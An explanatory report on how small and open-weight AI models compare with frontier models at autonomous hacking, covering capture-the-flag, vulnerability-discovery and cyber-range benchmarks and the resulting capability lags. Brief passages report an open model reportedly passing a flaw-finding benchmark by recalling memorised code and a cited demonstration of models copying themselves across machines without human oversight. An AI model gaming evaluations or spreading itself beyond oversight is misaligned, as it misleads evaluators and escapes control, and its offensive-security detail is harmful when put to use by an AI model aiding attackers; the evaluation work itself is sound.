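# How Small and Open-Weight AI Models Compare with Frontier Models at Autonomous Hacking

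## What is compared, and how hacking ability is measured

Autonomous hacking is the use of an AI model to carry out all or part of a cyberattack with no person guiding the steps. The model runs ordinary security tools, reads the output and picks the next command, repeating this until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The best models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time by the third quarter of 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested leading models since 2023.

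The strongest results so far have come from closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its behaviour) are files that anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. So whenever a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders want to know how long they have before an open-weight model has it too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that interval as preparation time.

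### The claim

One common view is that the time open-weight and small models take to catch up with frontier models depends on the length of the attack. They can do short hacking tasks that need a single skill within months. Long intrusions without human help take them much longer to master, because they lose track of what they are doing over many steps.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, contains the fullest account of AI models' weakness at hacking strategy. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, found that the models of that time were good at tactics, such as writing correct commands and proposing sensible next probes, but poor at strategy. They had trouble holding a plan over thousands of interactions, remembering the network and their earlier actions, and abandoning a dead end. These findings are about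 the best public models, not open-weight models in particular.

In AISI's 2025 report, open models trailed closed ones by about four months on a general index of benchmarks, and by up to eight months on longer tasks from METR, a research non-profit. AISI suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers might tune harder for well-known benchmarks. Such tuning would inflate open models' scores on short tests, so the gap would be wider on long tasks even if open models had no special weakness there.

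The claim is therefore about both timing and cause, and evidence can support the timing without supporting the cause. An open-weight model that matched a recent closed model on short tasks but only an older one on long intrusions would support the timing. Equal lags on both would count against the claim, as would an open-weight or small model completing a long intrusion soon after the frontier closed models did.

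The cause of a failed attack is harder to establish. If an open model can perform every skill an intrusion needs when evaluators test the skills separately, but still fails the full attack, that is good evidence that it loses track of the plan. It would also be good evidence if software that keeps notes for the model closed the gap. If the model instead repeatedly stops at one step that needs a skill it also lacks in isolation, the missing skill is enough to explain the failure. AISI acknowledges that its progress curves cannot show whether a model stalls because it has too little hacking skill or too little ability to sustain planning.

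### Open is not the same as small

Openness determines who controls a model and size determines what hardware it needs, though people often conflate the two. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is open-weight but very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it has many sub-networks and uses only a few for each piece of text. The technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the size of the activated part as 104 billion parameters. Whoever runs the model must still store all the parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a single graphics processor holds.

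Small models, which run on a single graphics processor or one ordinary machine, raise a different worry from large ones because an attacker can use them without owning or renting a data centre. A strong score for Kimi K3 is evidence about attackers with access to serious computing power, not about those with only a laptop. A small model's success on a hacking puzzle is also little evidence of whether the largest open models can take over a network.

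(Open-weight is also a weaker condition than open-source. In AISI's usage an open-source developer publishes the code and training process as well. For someone who wants to run a model without supervision, the weights are enough.)

### Four kinds of test

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and other narrow tasks that isolate one skill. In a CTF challenge, the model solves a staged puzzle by retrieving a hidden string. Another typical narrow task is reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled form. AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience.

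Narrow tasks can still be long, and the longest in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the suite, and the remaining durations are expert estimates.

The top score on Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be close to saturation. Two models that both score near 100% look equally capable even if one is far stronger. A saturated test therefore makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are, and this distortion affects the same short tasks on which the claim predicts a short lag.

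Vulnerability discovery usually takes longer. The model gets real software and must find a flaw that an attacker could use. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reviews several benchmarks, which differ in how closely they match this task. CyberGym covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Its main criterion for success is an input that reproduces the known flaw by crashing the program, which is easier than finding an unreported one. BountyBench has 40 cases from web applications, with separate success criteria for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw.

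In exploit development, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley divide this work into 16 measurable capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code, and the highest includes arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker runs any program on the target. Each tier makes the next one possible, so exploiting even a single flaw involves a long chain of dependent stages. This complicates the claim's distinction between short single-skill work and long intrusions, because exploit development has features of both. A low score could mean that the model lacks a rare skill or that it could not sustain a long effort.

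The longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The range that evaluators cite most, AISI's "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. It differs from the 12-hour narrow task more in structure than in length, because a range requires different skills in sequence and each step depends on what the model found earlier.

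AISI's ranges also leave out much of a real attack. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for tripping an alarm. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. A model that finishes a range has therefore shown that it can attack a weakly defended network of modest size. For this reason, RAND wants future tests to include active defenders.

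### What surrounds the model in a test

The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. One such condition is the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps its notes and prompts it to continue. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved harness needed about 13% as many tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers count text) as the old one to reach a 25% success rate.

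Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and they seldom do it equally for both sides of a comparison. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models it tested in 2026, and it thinks its results slightly understate those models' best performance.

The token budget is the most text a model may process in one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from larger budgets. To let models work for that long, AISI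 also supplied some of their memory through the harness, with a tool that condenses the record of earlier work so that more of it fits in the context window.

Even so, AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens. The cap understates what models can do, but it keeps results comparable over the years, and without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can complete. Because a low cap could hide the advantage of newer closed models and so shrink the measured lag, AISI also raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full suite of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

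The remaining condition is safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, which developers place around closed models and ordinary customers cannot turn off. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the US closed models with system-level safeguards disabled because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. With the filters running, a low score could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that a filter had stopped it.

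*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out a drawback of this comparison, which is that it does not test closed models as developers ordinarily serve them. An attacker might do better with a weaker open model than with a filtered closed one, and the scores do not show which would work better. They do help show when an ability that a closed developer once controlled becomes available to people whom no developer can supervise.

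### Why long chains fail

Long intrusions are hard partly because each step adds another chance to fail. If a model has the same independent probability *p* of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is *p*³². If it can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, so a 10% failure rate falls to 10% of 10%, or 1%.

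| Success at each step | Finishes all 32, no retries | Average steps completed, no retries | Success at each step with one retry | Finishes all 32 with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 27 | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 99.75% | 92% |
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 99% | 72% |

Models that succeed 99% and 95% of the time are hard to tell apart on a one-step test, but over 32 steps without retries, the stronger one finishes almost four times as often. A modest gap in ordinary skill can therefore produce a much larger gap on a range, even if the weaker model remembers everything and never strays from its plan. So a longer lag on ranges is, by itself, poor evidence that open models lose track of long tasks.

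The retry columns show that recovering from errors can make up for a lower success rate. In this calculation, a 90% model that notices each failure and retries once does as well as a 99% model that never retries, so retrying has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Evaluators treat this kind of recovery as part of long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep a plan, remember findings and recover from mistakes over many dependent steps.

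Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the same reasoning to tasks of any length. If every stretch of a task carries the same independent risk of ending the attempt, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Under this assumption, the horizon works like a half-life, and the chance of success halves with each additional horizon of task length. A model with a one-hour horizon would finish a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

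Ord later withdrew the assumption of constant risk, reporting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Models do better than the simple formula predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The table therefore probably underestimates their chance of success on long attacks.

It also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 97%, and a chain of 32 steps that each succeeded at that rate would finish in 39% of attempts. The actual chain finishes in about 10%. Retries also help less than the table suggests, because a model that fails a step because it lacks the skill will probably fail it again. Errors can also carry over from one step to another. For example, a wrong belief about the network at step 4 can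 cause step 20 to fail without any visible failure in between.

One hard step can also keep a model from reaching the later ones. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview, a restricted closed model from Anthropic, had failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's industrial range. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result did not necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

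### Reading a lag in months

A lag is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open or small model that matches it on some test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On AISI's narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag is four months. On the ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag is up to seven months. This pattern fits the timing half of the claim, although AISI treats the range figure as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

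The lag can be calculated in either direction. For GLM-5.2, AISI started from the open model and looked back for a closed model of equal ability. In its 2025 report, AISI started from each leading closed model and counted the months until the first open model matched or passed it. Counting forward gives no measured lag for some closed models, because no open model has caught up with them yet. An average over the matched models leaves out these slowest cases and is therefore too short.

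The choice of date also matters a little. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so for up to eleven days the model was called open but its weights were not available.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. When closed frontier models jump in ability, the best open model may still match a closed model from four months earlier while falling much further behind the newest one. AISI saw two of the largest jumps in its testing in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that the four-month figure does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

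## Small models on capture-the-flag challenges

Memory is the main limit on which models an attacker with modest hardware can run. A graphics processor has to hold the model's weights and the text the model is working on, and a model that does not fit runs very slowly or not at all.

Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, 27 GB at 8 bits and 14 GB at 4 bits. The lost precision seems to do little harm on short security tasks. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran five compressed models and their full-precision originals on the same ten tasks, three times each. Four of the five compressed versions succeeded in at least as many attempts as their originals.

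### What fits on one processor

Models that run on one processor can need very different hardware. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) used only models under 6 GB, which a home computer can run. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis called OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer processor (quoted in Willison, 2025).

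| Model | Memory for the weights | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (Google) | under 6 GB at 4 bits | a home computer |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 GB at 8 bits | one workstation processor |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | under 80 GB | one data-centre processor |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | at least 180 GB | one of the largest data-centre processors |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | about 250 GB at 4 bits | one server with several processors |
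| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | about 1,560 GB | many processors |

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, like Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one piece of text. Beam is therefore a large model in this comparison, and its hacking results are not evidence about small ones.

The best open model that fits on one graphics processor scores 40 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which measures general ability rather than hacking skill, and the best that fits on one server scores 52.6. Those scores are 23 and 10 points below the top score, according to the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report on open AI, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3 is too large for either setup. Its files take up about 1.56 TB even when compressed, and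 the setup Mozilla lists for running it has 64 or more processors.

Without a hardware limit, the best open model was two or three points behind the closed leader. When Mozilla launched the first edition of its report in July, it announced that the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed to 3%, but on one processor the gap was about 37% in the September scores. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The often-quoted lag of about four months also comes from models running in data centres, so it should not be applied to those on a laptop.

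### Training small models on published solutions

Much of the evidence on small models and hacking comes from three public sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. InterCode-CTF has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a teaching site for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university-level competition held between 2017 and 2023, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Some of the challenges had stopped working, and after Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) made repairs for *Cyber-Zero*, 323 of the 340 were usable.

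Zhuo and colleagues attributed open models' poor results on these sets to a shortage of training data. Organisers usually shut down the servers behind a challenge after the competition, so nobody can record a model solving it. The players' written solutions remain available, and the team collected 6,188 of them, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions.

They then used a large model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, to act out each solution. One copy played a competitor who saw only the challenge, and a second played the terminal, making up plausible output for each command. The second copy also had the written solution and could give a short hint when the competitor got stuck. Without these hints, the competitor seldom found the flag. They kept only the simulated sessions that ended with the correct flag and passed several format checks, and used 9,464 of them to further train existing open models.

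The table gives the share of challenges that three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 solved in a single attempt, before and after this training.

| Model size | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% → 64.8% | 1.6% → 6.3% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 60.4% → 73.6% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 12.5% → 20.0% | 20.1% → 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 65.9% → 82.4% | 4.7% → 13.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 33.4% |

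The 32-billion-parameter model went from 71 solved challenges to 108. Most of its successes were on the high-school set, and it failed 33 of the 40 Cybench challenges. The 14-billion-parameter model solved one more Cybench challenge than the 32-billion-parameter one, which suggests that scores on a set of 40 are noisy.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues report that their best model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324. They describe both as proprietary, although DeepSeek had released the weights of its model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 also generated the training data for their model, which is much smaller and fits on one processor. The version of Claude they tested came out in October 2024 and *Cyber-Zero* in August 2025, a lag of about ten months. That is longer than the four months AISI found for a large open model in 2026, but the tests and dates differ too much for a direct comparison.

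The training sessions and the test attempts each had at most 40 exchanges between competitor and terminal, so the experiment measured short attempts by models trained only on short attempts. Within that limit, the training seems to have improved more than security knowledge, since Zhuo and colleagues observed that the trained models handled noisy output better and got stuck less often.

### Developers' tests of smaller models

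Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers pre-release tests of Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one processor. Meta compared CWM with three larger open models from 2025. Each model had ten tries of up to 15 minutes at every challenge, and passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once.

| Test | CWM (32 billion) | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder (480 billion) | Llama 4 Maverick |
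|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Private exploit challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Cybench, the small model scored as well as one 15 times its size. All four models scored far below closed frontier models, the best of which had reached 82% by November 2025.

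The Hack The Box test, which uses practice machines from a commercial training site, is the most useful for working out why the models failed. Breaking into each machine takes several steps. Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result so it could continue to the next. Even with this help, and counting its best of ten tries at each machine, CWM completed only 41% of the steps on average.

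Meta attributes the failures to difficulty maintaining context and building on earlier steps. That is probably part of the explanation, but the test had already removed much of this difficulty. A model that can do 41% of the steps would complete five in a row only about 1% of the time, even if it never forgot anything. The two largest models completed more steps than CWM but had no such lead on Cybench, so size may matter more as tasks get longer. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only ten machines and no model took over any of them. Also, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a Cybench challenge instead of attempting it, so its scores may understate its ability.

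Meta also tested the models as released. It assumed an attacker without the expertise to retrain a model, though it acknowledged that other open-model developers, including OpenAI, had explored the effects of retraining for harmful purposes. The omission matters because anyone who downloads open weights can train them further. *Cyber-Zero* gives a rough idea of the effect. Its training raised the number of Cybench challenges solved by the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 2 to 7, and anyone with the skill and some rented processors could do the same kind of training. Testing an unmodified small model therefore gives a result closer to the minimum than the maximum of what an attacker could achieve with it.

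*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) calls Nova 2.0 Lite "frontier-scale", despite the model's name. Amazon offers it as a service, so its results are evidence about cheaper hosted models rather than models people can run at home. In Cybench's guided mode, which splits each challenge into smaller questions, it beat the older Nova 1.0 Pro by 7.5% across 40 challenges, or three challenges if the figure is in percentage points. Most of the gain was on challenges rated easy or very easy.

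In one challenge, Nova 2.0 Lite found the flaw and identified the value in memory it had to change, but never produced a working exploit. A simpler reading is that it could explain the attack but not carry it out, though Krishna and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the model's abilities suit defensive and educational work.

### Missing skills and lost plans

Nordio and Lotto suspected that small models lose track of what they are doing because the output of earlier commands piles up and confuses them. To test this, they split the work between two copies of the same model. One copy keeps short summaries and chooses a strategy. The other starts with a blank record, tries that strategy, reports back and stops. If the accumulated output is the main problem, this should help a great deal.

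Nordio and Lotto tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models on picoCTF challenges from InterCode-CTF. In a single ordinary attempt, the larger model (E4B) solved 23% of them and the smaller one (E2B) solved 14%. When the two-copy system took over after a failed ordinary attempt, the scores rose to 39% and 19%. Nordio and Lotto stress that the system solved 18.5% of the tasks that E4B had failed on its own. But the system also had more tries, so the fair comparison is with repeating the ordinary attempt using a similar number of tokens. With E4B, three ordinary attempts solved 35% using about 7,900 tokens, while the two-copy system solved 39% using about 8,700. With E2B, repeated ordinary attempts solved 22%, more than the two-copy system did, and used fewer tokens.

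Keeping the record short helped the stronger model a little and the weaker one not at all. Length was hardly a problem anyway, because an ordinary attempt averaged only about 2,700 tokens, roughly a thousandth of what AISI allows on its narrow tasks. The models had a command for giving up, and Nordio and Lotto wonder whether it made them quit too early. Under both methods, E4B failed more than half of the challenges, which picoCTF's organisers wrote for high-school students.

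García-Carrasco and colleagues provide more detail on how small models fail. They tested twelve versions of Qwen, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on ten short, single-goal tasks from CyberGym. In each task, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must build a file that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Each attempt ran on one 96 GB processor for up to two hours.

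Even the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14 of its 18 attempts at the six easier tasks, though two of those tasks accept almost any file, which inflates every model's score. The 4- and 9-billion models solved none of the four harder tasks. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts at them, Qwen3.6 in 4, and a compressed Qwen3.8 in 8.

In almost every attempt that the team examined, including failed ones, the model named the faulty function and correctly explained the flaw. When attempts failed, it was usually because the model couldn't turn that explanation into a working file. Success fell steeply as the size of the benchmark's own solution file grew, probably because a larger file has to satisfy more formatting rules before the program reaches the faulty code. The two tasks with solution files of around 250 KB produced 3 successes in 72 attempts. Building a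 working file looks like a single hard skill that the models mostly lack.

Other failures look more like a model losing track of its plan. On one image-processing task, many attempts began every file with the first byte of a different image format, so the program rejected the files before reaching the flaw. One 27-billion-parameter model submitted 243 files with this mistake, and from the 18th onwards it repeated the same reasoning word for word until time ran out. A newer model of the same size submitted 27 rejected files, then inspected its own output, spotted the wrong byte and succeeded with the 28th. All 13 attempts that never corrected the byte failed, while 12 of the 16 that had it right from the start succeeded.

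In these attempts, the model first made a mistake because it lacked knowledge, then failed because it did not go back and check. Scoring only the final result does not separate these two causes. Submitting more files alone did not help much. About half of the attempts that submitted anything succeeded with the first file. Of those that did not, 15% succeeded with the second, and each file after that had roughly a 3% chance.

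Slow hardware also limits how much work a small model can do before time runs out. On the harder tasks, a typical attempt by the 27-billion-parameter models took 72 tool calls with Qwen3.5 and 203 with Qwen3.8. At full precision, Qwen3.8 hit the two-hour limit in 7 of its 12 attempts and succeeded in 4. The compressed version generated text nearly twice as fast and succeeded in 8, and García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute two of the four extra successes to speed. A short time limit can therefore make a small model seem worse at sustained work than it is.

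There is less evidence on whole networks. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite work by Rigaki and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model for attacks in simulated networks and found it comparable to much larger commercial models on penetration-testing tasks. Nordio and Lotto cite a 2026 demonstration in which models on consumer hardware found vulnerabilities, exploited them and copied themselves across several machines without human oversight. Either could be a counterexample to the claim that small models fail at long intrusions, but neither summary gives the number of steps. A series of similar break-ins is much easier than a 32-step attack in which every step is different.

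### What published solutions do to the scores

CTF scores also depend on what a model read during training. Solutions to public challenges are widely available online, as the *Cyber-Zero* collection shows, and a model that has read one may recall it instead of solving the challenge. Zhuo and colleagues left out solutions to challenges from the competitions in their three test sets, so their training did not teach the answers directly. Qwen3 may still have seen those solutions when Alibaba first trained it. That would inflate its scores both before and after the extra training, so the size of the gain is more trustworthy than the final score.

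Old challenges with many solutions online are an easier test than new ones. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) studied live events in the 2025–26 season, where players used frontier models. At one event the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. Of the other three, one was too large for the tools, one ran on a physical games console and one required talking the organisers into something in person. The paper found that the web exploitation challenges that were still hard for AI had no published precursor, and that they became easier as soon as someone wrote up a solution.

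Private challenges avoid much of this problem, and the four models in Meta's test did worse on them, solving 8% to 17% of the 12 private exploit challenges compared with 18% to 28% of the public Cybench set. The private set may be harder, so the difference does not prove that the models had memorised anything.

Researchers can also read the full record of an attempt to see how the model got the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) does this for 240 public challenges, including challenges from InterCode-CTF and Cybench, using two AI models as judges. The six models it examines were among the strongest available, so it doesn't show how often small models rely on recall.

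Recall also affects lags. When a small model from 2026 matches a closed model from 2024 on Cybench, it has had two more years of published solutions to learn from, which makes the lag look too short. But a small model probably memorises fewer solutions than a large one trained on the same text, which would make the lag look too long. None of these tests separates the two effects.

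## Finding flaws in real software

Capture-the-flag challenges contain flaws planted for players to find, while the flaws in real software are unintended and scattered through a great deal of sound code. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic highlighted a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD that gives a remote attacker complete control of a machine. It let only selected partners use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable model.

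Within two days, the security firm AISLE disputed that the work needed a restricted model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) that small, cheap open models had recovered much of the same analysis. If he is right, open models barely lagged in this skill. Fort also concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, but he has a commercial interest in that conclusion because AISLE runs its own system for finding flaws.

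### The AISLE test

Fort extracted the flawed function from FreeBSD, told the models where its input came from, and asked each model in a single request to assess it for security problems. The models could not use tools or run code. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

Four of the eight models (the two gpt-oss models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B) are open and fit on one graphics processor. The other four include Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is closed, and DeepSeek R1, which is open but has 671 billion parameters.

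The OpenBSD flaw is harder to see because it depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Fort's grades for the models' explanations of it ranged from A+ to F. After a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired function, Fort added a test that ran six models three times each on the repaired version.

| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that correctly called the repaired FreeBSD function safe |
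|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

The six models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty function, but in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Always answering "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the faulty code. The models did better than that, since they explained the real flaw correctly, but three of them gave the same verdict on both versions.

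Only gpt-oss-120b did well on all of these tests, but it failed a simple Java exercise that gpt-oss-20b passed. Fort takes such reversals as evidence that hacking skill is "jagged", meaning that a model's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Critics mainly objected to how Fort supplied the code. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw, and said the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

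Giving a model one function and asking about its security shows it where to look and suggests that something is wrong. Fort's prompts often added hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. A model searching a whole codebase has to choose which of thousands of functions to examine, trace where their input comes from across many files, and rule out false leads. Fort described his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

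He replied that a good harness narrows the search. As he describes it, Anthropic's own system ranks files by how exposed they are to attackers, has the model examine them, and checks suspected flaws by running the program. AISLE's system works similarly. If software can choose the code and supply the question, a cheap model can examine every function in turn, and this wide coverage makes up for its weaker judgement.

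AISLE has more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects to support this. Fort later reported in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. These finds are good evidence for AISLE's system but weak evidence about small open models, because AISLE used a range of models in this work, including Anthropic's. The three extra flaws show that Anthropic's search was incomplete, but not how many of Anthropic's finds AISLE would have missed.

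Closed models have also found vulnerabilities in whole codebases. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs fixed in a single Firefox release, 180 of them rated high severity. The two searches probably differed in effort as well as in model, so the ratio between these counts doesn't measure the models' relative skill. But Mozilla, which maintains Firefox and didn't develop the model, judged the 271 bugs to be real.

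### CyberGym

CyberGym, the benchmark in which a model reproduces known flaws by crashing the program, can be used to estimate how much it helps a model to be pointed to the flaw. The flaws in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) come from a Google service that continuously tests open-source software. Half of the codebases have more than about 387,000 lines of code.

The benchmark has four levels of help:

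- At level 0, the model gets only the source code.
- At level 1, the standard setting, it also gets a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, with its type, cause and approximate location.
- At level 2, it also gets the record of where the program crashed.
- At level 3, it also gets the repair.

GPT-4.1, a closed model from 2025, reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0. Without the couple of dozen words that describe the flaw at level 1, it lost more than 60% of its successes. The comparison slightly understates the model's ability to search, because a level 0 attempt that finds a different real flaw usually earns nothing. When developers quote a CyberGym score without giving the level, it is probably a level 1 score, which measures a task between Fort's test, where the function was supplied, and a real search.

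Level 1 scores still seem to predict, to some extent, how well a model finds unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects for unknown flaws with no description to work from. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22. When set to reason at length, GPT-5 had also scored higher than GPT-4.1 at level 1, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

In 2025, open 32-billion-parameter models specialised for software engineering each solved 2% or less of the CyberGym benchmark. The best closed model in the same comparison solved 17.9%, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning solved 22.0% of a 300-task subset. In August 2026, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, a large model whose weights it planned to release two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that score is higher than that of Anthropic's closed model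 Fable 5.

Z.ai reported the 84.5% itself, and had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. The model may also have remembered some answers, because the newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025 and a model from 2026 could have seen every flaw and its repair in training. Wang and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by comparing four models' results on flaws from before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. But none of those models solved more than 12% of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a model that solves most of them.

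*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a more direct test by Irregular. Code that GLM-5.3 recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the patched version of a program could find the flaw by noticing what has changed. That would help an attacker whose target has not installed the patch, but not one looking for a flaw that nobody has reported.

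Irregular had also given the earlier GLM-5.2 open-ended research goals on real targets, with no description to start from. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model inspected source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but solved nothing. It had done decently on bounded tasks, so it may have failed here because searching is the harder skill. The cause could equally be the length of the work, since open-ended research takes the longest.

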